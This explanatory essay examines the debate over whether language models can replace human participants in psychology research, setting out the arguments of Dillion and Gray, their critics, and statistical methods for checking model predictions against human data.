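In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, name Dillion's article as an example of the belief that AI systems can replace participants. They call confusing such systems with human minds dehumanizing and a category error, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not. The charge is somewhat unfair to Dillion and her colleagues, who put the model's "mind" in quotation marks and wrote that psychologists still need to study "messy fleshy minds".

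Van Rooij and Guest's point that prediction is not explanation is harder to answer. People could predict the tides long before they could explain them by the pull of the moon. A tide table can be very accurate, but it doesn't explain the tides. By the same reasoning, a model whose moral ratings correlated perfectly with people's would predict their moral judgments without explaining them.

Human ratings alone don't explain why people judge as they do, either. But a psychologist who wants to know why people condemn a coach for cheering the other team can question those people, time their responses or put them under pressure, and the findings will be about people. Investigating a model in the same way will show how the model produces its ratings, which may be quite different from how people reach theirs.

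In the Nautilus essay, a language researcher explains that people say "uh" more often before rare words because those words take longer to find in memory. A chatbot could learn to put "uh" in the same places by copying the pattern, without having any trouble finding the word, and a transcript might not reveal the difference. The researcher also describes work by Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen on how long people take to read a sentence. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting reading times. Since then, more accurate models have predicted reading times less well. They underestimate how hard some sentences are for people, apparently because they don't share the limits of human working memory, so psychologists studying those limits need human participants.

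Van Rooij and Guest also rely on a mathematical argument from an earlier paper with colleagues, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that training a system to match human cognition in general is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow impossibly fast as situations become more complex. For example, if situations are described by yes-or-no features, ten features allow 1,024 different situations, and fifty allow more than a quadrillion. They conclude that any system built in a realistic time is a "decoy". But this argument is about matching people across an unlimited range of situations. It doesn't show how well a particular model will predict answers to a particular questionnaire, which psychologists would have to test.

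### Questions that fit on a screen

Crockett and Messeri's most distinctive argument concerns how cheap simulation would affect a whole field. They compare it to farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but allows one disease to destroy the harvest. When scientists favor the questions their tools can answer, they argue, their field becomes more productive but also more vulnerable to shared errors. Researchers also mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses there are, which Crockett and Messeri call an illusion of exploratory breadth. A better model would not fix this, and might make it worse, because people would trust it more.

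When online studies became popular, psychologists began to rely more on participants' reports about themselves and less on observed behavior, because questionnaires are easy to put online. According to Nautilus, Crockett and Messeri think that surrogates will extend this shift, since researchers check them against human data from the same simple computer tasks. They write that the distance grows between "the complicated human and the tamed laboratory subject".

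In Dillion's experiment, a perfect match on the lost wallet with $50 in it would show what Americans say on a screen about the act, but not what any of them does on finding a wallet.

The Nautilus essay describes a method its author helped develop as a graduate student to study how people understand speech. The team tracked participants' eyes as they followed spoken instructions to move real objects. Participants wore a heavy device on their heads, and the team went through the video frame by frame. Nobody knew whether the method would work. A language model could not have helped predict the results, because almost nothing was known about how speech guides the eyes.

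The evidence for this narrowing is still indirect. The effect of online studies is a precedent, and few social scientists had adopted simulations in 2025. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), Crockett cites work by Qianyue Hao and colleagues on AI tools in science generally, which, according to its title, "expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus". Messeri and Crockett also cite evidence that diverse teams produce more influential research, but it concerns the people who do the science, and the same may not hold for the people they study.

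Crockett's essay adds a commercial reason to expect narrowing. As public funding becomes scarce, social scientists turn to technology companies for money, which gives them an incentive to choose questions that suit the companies' tools and do not embarrass their owners. Crockett recommends tools built for specific tasks, open models, disclosure of industry funding, and continued support for qualitative and ethnographic research. Crockett does not argue against using AI in psychology, and Crockett's own laboratory uses machine learning to help analyze what people post on social media, without replacing the people who wrote the posts.

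*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* (2025), a preprint replying directly to Crockett and Messeri, builds on the same distinction. It calls their critique "correct but incomplete" and argues that they confuse models that replace participants with models that make it easier to study a wider range of people. Cross-cultural studies are expensive, some marginalized communities resist the usual methods of recruitment, and people from the past can no longer be studied directly. The preprint argues that models could lower these barriers, as long as researchers check the results against human data.

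This answers the worry about narrowing and helps indirectly with representation, because cheaper preparation could leave more money for recruiting people outside the West. It does not try to defend simulated participants against either objection. Its own examples also differ. A model that helps translate and adapt a questionnaire could make a study in Tanzania affordable, and Tanzanians would still answer the questions. Researchers can check a model of people from the past only against surviving records. When a community resists recruitment, Agnew and colleagues would see its members as using a power that participants ought to have. A model could help researchers explain a study to them in their own language, but they would still have to be free to refuse.

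## Is this replacement or only help, and how have Dillion and Gray answered?

Harding, D'Alessandro, Laskowski and Long think the uses that Dillion and her colleagues proposed are much like having a model help translate a questionnaire, which doesn't replace anyone who fills it in. They published their argument online in July 2023, in a three-page opinion column in the journal *AI & Society*. They call the correlation of 0.95 impressive and assume, for the sake of argument, that a model's answers can reflect the typical opinion of some populations fairly accurately. Their main objections would therefore stand even if the scenarios weren't in GPT-3.5's training data.

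### Hypotheses, pilots and corroboration

Harding and colleagues consider the three recommended uses in turn. They say that work on hypotheses doesn't inherently involve participants, so a model has nobody to replace. That is true of thinking up ideas, but Dillion and her colleagues also wanted to try out dozens of half-formed ideas on a model, which psychologists sometimes do with a small pilot sample. If a model weeds out most of the ideas first, fewer people take part in pilots, which is replacement on a small scale even if every surviving idea is still tested on people.

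Models may not be very good at this weeding. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which Cui and colleagues repeated 156 published studies with language models. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a single model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost useless to a researcher, because a hypothesis with a 50 percent chance of being true would end at 49 percent. Small effects are a particular problem, and psychologists study many of them. When Manning and colleagues used a model to predict the direction of 12 effects, it got ten right and missed two of the smaller ones.

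Harding and colleagues object more strongly to using models for piloting. A pilot should show which questions people misunderstand or find hard, and a program built to process text won't share those difficulties. Later results support them. D'Alessandro and Thompson, in *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research*, describe a study in which six language models averaged 81 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. A psychologist who piloted such a test on those models would think it far too easy. Models misread questions too, as Schröder's rewordings showed, but when a model overlooks the word "shave", a researcher can't tell from that how many people would overlook it.

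Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, has a related weakness. Xie and Zhu found that it could predict some human choices better than traditional cognitive models even after they deleted the task description. It had probably learned regularities in the sequences of choices, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice. D'Alessandro and Thompson point out that a researcher who piloted new instructions on Centaur might conclude that the change would not affect people, when Centaur had ignored the instructions.

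Dillion and her colleagues suggested a more statistical kind of piloting, in which researchers check whether a model's answers to different questions relate to one another as theory predicts. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*. They gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on six moral domains 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 3,902 people from 19 populations. The questionnaire was new in 2023, so the model had probably not seen it. As D'Alessandro and Thompson report, people's judgments about purity and loyalty correlated positively, while GPT-3.5's correlated negatively. GPT-3.5's answers also had a variance 43 to 121 times smaller than people's, depending on the domain.

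The reversed correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The human correlation compares different people, whereas the model's compares repeated answers from one program. Abdurahman and colleagues themselves liken this to asking the same participant repeatedly. The reversed correlation may reflect only how the model generates text, not how moral values are related. Still, a psychologist who applied the 2023 suggestion in the simplest way would have got the wrong pattern, at least from GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete.

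Models seem more useful as editors. Beghetto and colleagues had GPT-4 review a scale for measuring "possibility thinking", and it picked out three flawed items, two of which had also caused trouble in separate tests with people. The best revised version combined nine items written by people with three written by GPT-4. This helps researchers pilot a scale, but it doesn't use the model as a participant.

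Harding and colleagues are right about corroboration almost by definition, because a model can corroborate human data only if somebody has collected some. But a psychologist might use a model to check a finding instead of recruiting a second human sample, and the model would then replace that sample. The column doesn't cover this case.

### When the model gives a surprising answer

Dillion's title hints at a larger role for models, and Harding and colleagues test that idea with a thought experiment. A psychologist gives a model a new moral scenario that no person has rated and gets a surprising answer. People might judge the act that way, the model might have reacted to a detail the psychologist hadn't considered, or the scenario might be too unlike anything in its training data. Harding and colleagues say the psychologist can't tell which explanation is right without asking people.

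A model with a good track record can still be unreliable when its answer is surprising. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time, both when people approve of an act and when they disapprove. A psychologist uses it on 1,000 new acts, each of which she thinks has only a 5 percent chance of approval. If her expectations are sound, people will approve of 50 acts, and the model will correctly identify about 48 of them. It will also wrongly report approval for about 48 of the other 950, so its surprising answers will be right only half the time. If she had instead been 95 percent confident of approval, the same answer would have raised her confidence to 99.7 percent, but she would have had little reason to consult the model.

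Harding and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that nobody can assess how informative the answer is without further human work. In this example, the answer raises the chance of approval from 5 to 50 percent, which is a very good reason to run a study but not a replacement for one. Asking the model to explain its answer won't settle the matter either. Hullman and colleagues cite several findings that models' explanations can leave out features of the prompt that affected their answers. People also explain their reasons poorly, but psychologists have spent decades learning how those explanations go wrong.

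### Weak evidence and experimental data

Harding and colleagues accept the 2023 article's advice that data from models should change a researcher's beliefs only slightly. They write that if GPT-4 classifies controlled forest burns as morally good, this gives a little reassurance that some people would agree. But many sources of information, such as a colleague's hunch, can do the same without counting as experimental data.

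Many small changes of belief can add up to a large one if the answers behind them are independent. Suppose each of ten independent answers is one and a half times as likely when a hypothesis is true as when it is false. Together they would favor the hypothesis by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, which would raise its probability from 50 percent to 98 percent. But ten answers from one model are not independent, because whatever caused an error in the first will probably cause errors in the others. Using ten different models helps only to the extent that their training and their errors differ.

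Harding and colleagues don't say when useful evidence counts as experimental data. One reasonable requirement is that someone has measured the source's error on the quantity being studied, and statisticians have methods for doing that.

### Checking some of the answers

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a model alongside human data. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matches people in some cases and then trust it in similar ones. They might compare correlations, or test whether readers can tell the model's answers from people's. In statistical calibration, researchers use human answers to estimate the model's error and correct for it.

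Heuristic validation can fail even when a model is nearly always close. Suppose people in two political parties give $10 each to a charity on average, and a model predicts $10.50 for one party and $9.50 for the other. Its average error is zero, but a researcher comparing the parties would report a one-dollar difference that doesn't exist. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model labeled cases with 90 percent accuracy, yet an analysis based on its labels was off by about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

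Here is how a correction works, with invented numbers. A model rates 1,000 scenarios, and its ratings average 2.0. People also rate 100 of the scenarios, chosen at random. On those 100 the model averages 2.2 and people average 1.7, so the model runs 0.5 too high. Subtracting 0.5 from 2.0 gives a corrected estimate of 1.5 for all 1,000. The general formula is:

corrected average = people's average on the checked cases − λ × (model's average on the checked cases − model's average on all cases)

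The number λ sets how much weight the model gets. With λ at 1, the formula gives 1.7 − (2.2 − 2.0) = 1.5, as before. The model lowers the estimate because it shows that the 100 checked scenarios happened to be slightly more favorable than the rest. With λ at 0, the researcher ignores the model and reports 1.7. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless model gets a weight near zero.

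A researcher who wants an average can therefore check a properly chosen sample instead of every answer. If the psychologist had picked 100 famous scenarios that the model knew well, the correction might be quite wrong for the other 900.

The corrected average is also not a reliable guide to any single scenario. Matthew Grizzard and his team compared ratings from two OpenAI models, including the one Dillion used, with the average ratings of 940 people. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low. Subtracting 0.5 from every rating would move the ratings of good acts closer to people's and the ratings of bad acts further away. Researchers can estimate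 a separate correction for each kind of act, but that requires more human ratings.

So far, model predictions have only slightly reduced the number of human responses a study needs. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas by Broska and colleagues, who added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, a gain of about 13 percent. Another team found gains of up to 14 percent in two large social surveys.

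Dillion's correlation of 0.95 comes from comparing averages across very different acts, whereas most experiments depend on the answers of individuals, which are much harder to predict. With unlimited model answers and the best λ, each human answer is worth 1/(1 − r²) answers, where r is the correlation between the model's predictions and the human answers in the analysis. Each would be worth about ten at a correlation of 0.95 but only 1.14 at 0.35, which is close to the gains that researchers have achieved. A project that needed average ratings for thousands of varied scenarios could save far more than most experiments could.

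Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's error would be just as happy using those answers alone. Often the researcher would be, but for an expensive trial of a health intervention, even 13 percent could be worth having.

### Opinions that change

Harding and colleagues consider one last defense of replacement, that a future model might be accurate enough for psychologists to do without human participants. They reply that a model reflects opinion from the period of its training data, while moral views keep changing. These views can change quickly, as American attitudes toward LGBT issues did in the 2000s.

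Developers can retrain a model on newer text, and a chatbot with web search can read today's news. Both give the model more recent information, but neither shows whether its answers have changed as much as people's have. The training data still includes decades of older writing, and the people who write about a changing issue may not be typical of those who change their minds. A chatbot could look up the latest poll, but pollsters would still have to survey people to produce it.

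Telling a model which period to speak for may not work either. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a modern model examples of prose from an earlier period, but its output didn't match the period's style. After they fine-tuned the model, an automated judge couldn't tell its output from real period prose, but human readers could. They tested style, not opinion, so the study is only weak evidence about moral judgments.

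Harding and colleagues conclude that moral psychology will always need frequent work with human participants. Their argument shows that researchers must keep checking models against people, and more often where opinions change quickly. It doesn't show that every study needs participants, because some opinions, such as American views on torturing cats, are unlikely to shift much between two releases of a model.

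The same limit applies to models of individuals. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people in depth and built a simulation of each one. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80 percent of their answers, their simulation would get 68 percent right. Such simulations might spare people some follow-up surveys, but each one starts with a long interview and will become outdated as the person changes.

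### How one critic's position developed

William D'Alessandro, who co-wrote the column with three others, later wrote about the subject again with Jessica Thompson, an experimental psychologist at Oxford. By then researchers were using AI in so many ways that the pair found Dillion's proposals "rather modest". The column had denied that the evidence supported any interesting degree of replacement, but D'Alessandro and Thompson set out conditions under which simulated participants would be more credible. One is that researchers already know the model matches people closely on the kind of question being studied. Another is that the study can tolerate some error, for example because only the direction of an effect matters or because researchers can correct a known bias.

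Dillion and Gray still knew of no mainstream psychology journal that had published a study presenting findings about people based only on AI-generated data. They also share Crockett and Messeri's worry that researchers will drift toward questions that suit the tools.

One method they describe is hard to classify as replacing participants or supplementing them. Researchers record how people behave in a task, such as a game in which players can cooperate or betray each other, and train a program to behave the same way, mistakes included. A second program then practices on these "behavioural clones" to learn what encourages cooperation, and the researchers test the resulting strategy on new people. In 2023, McKee and colleagues used a version of this method to increase cooperation. The clones do what participants would do, but they don't take anyone's place, because no laboratory could have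 recruited enough people for all that practice. Testing the strategy on people would also reveal whether it works only on clones.

### What Dillion and Gray have said

Dillion and Gray do not appear to have published a direct reply to Harding and colleagues. Gray discussed several of the same problems with Axios in June 2023, when the original article was published and before the column appeared. He called GPT "literally just an AI system" and not the people psychologists want to study. He said it combines people's responses "in a very opaque way" that can distort them at any stage. He added that GPT gives an average, while social psychologists also care about how groups, cultures and identities vary.

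Axios also asked Gray about the complaint that models merely parrot what they have read. He replied that people, too, pick up talking points from the media, books and their parents, then elaborate on them and apply them to new situations. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks borrowed opinions can't be real, but it doesn't make a model a good participant. A woman who repeats her father's view of adultery now holds it herself, and her view is what the psychologist set out to study. A psychologist who gets the same view from a model still has to find out who holds it and how many people share it.

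Gray expected debate about the purpose of such research while junior researchers would "just start using it", and predicted that the two would collide.

Dillion and Gray have also studied a different question, what people think of a model's moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, which covered an early version, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

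People can like advice that differs from what they would have said themselves. In another part of the research, people also preferred GPT's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans, which if anything suggests that the explanations were not typical. Some of the preference may be for style, since D'Alessandro and Thompson note that readers often favor fluent AI text over work by human experts. Dillion and her colleagues also relied on human participants to evaluate the advice.

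Dillion still studies whether models can simulate participants, according to Penn State's *Danica Dillion* page, and has co-authored a test of how well models fit the values of different cultures. Lin, a psychologist on the critics' side, thanks both Dillion and Laskowski for comments on early drafts of *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024). Lin recommends using models as simulation tools and checking them against human data, which is close to what the 2023 article recommended.

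Gray later co-authored a proposal that treats outdated training data as an advantage rather than a problem. *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) suggests training models on writing from past periods to study how people thought then. But past writing came from an even narrower group of people than today's does. Michael Varnum told Scientific American that researchers might adjust the models for this bias and compare their answers with other historical records, and he called the problem "a real challenge to overcome".
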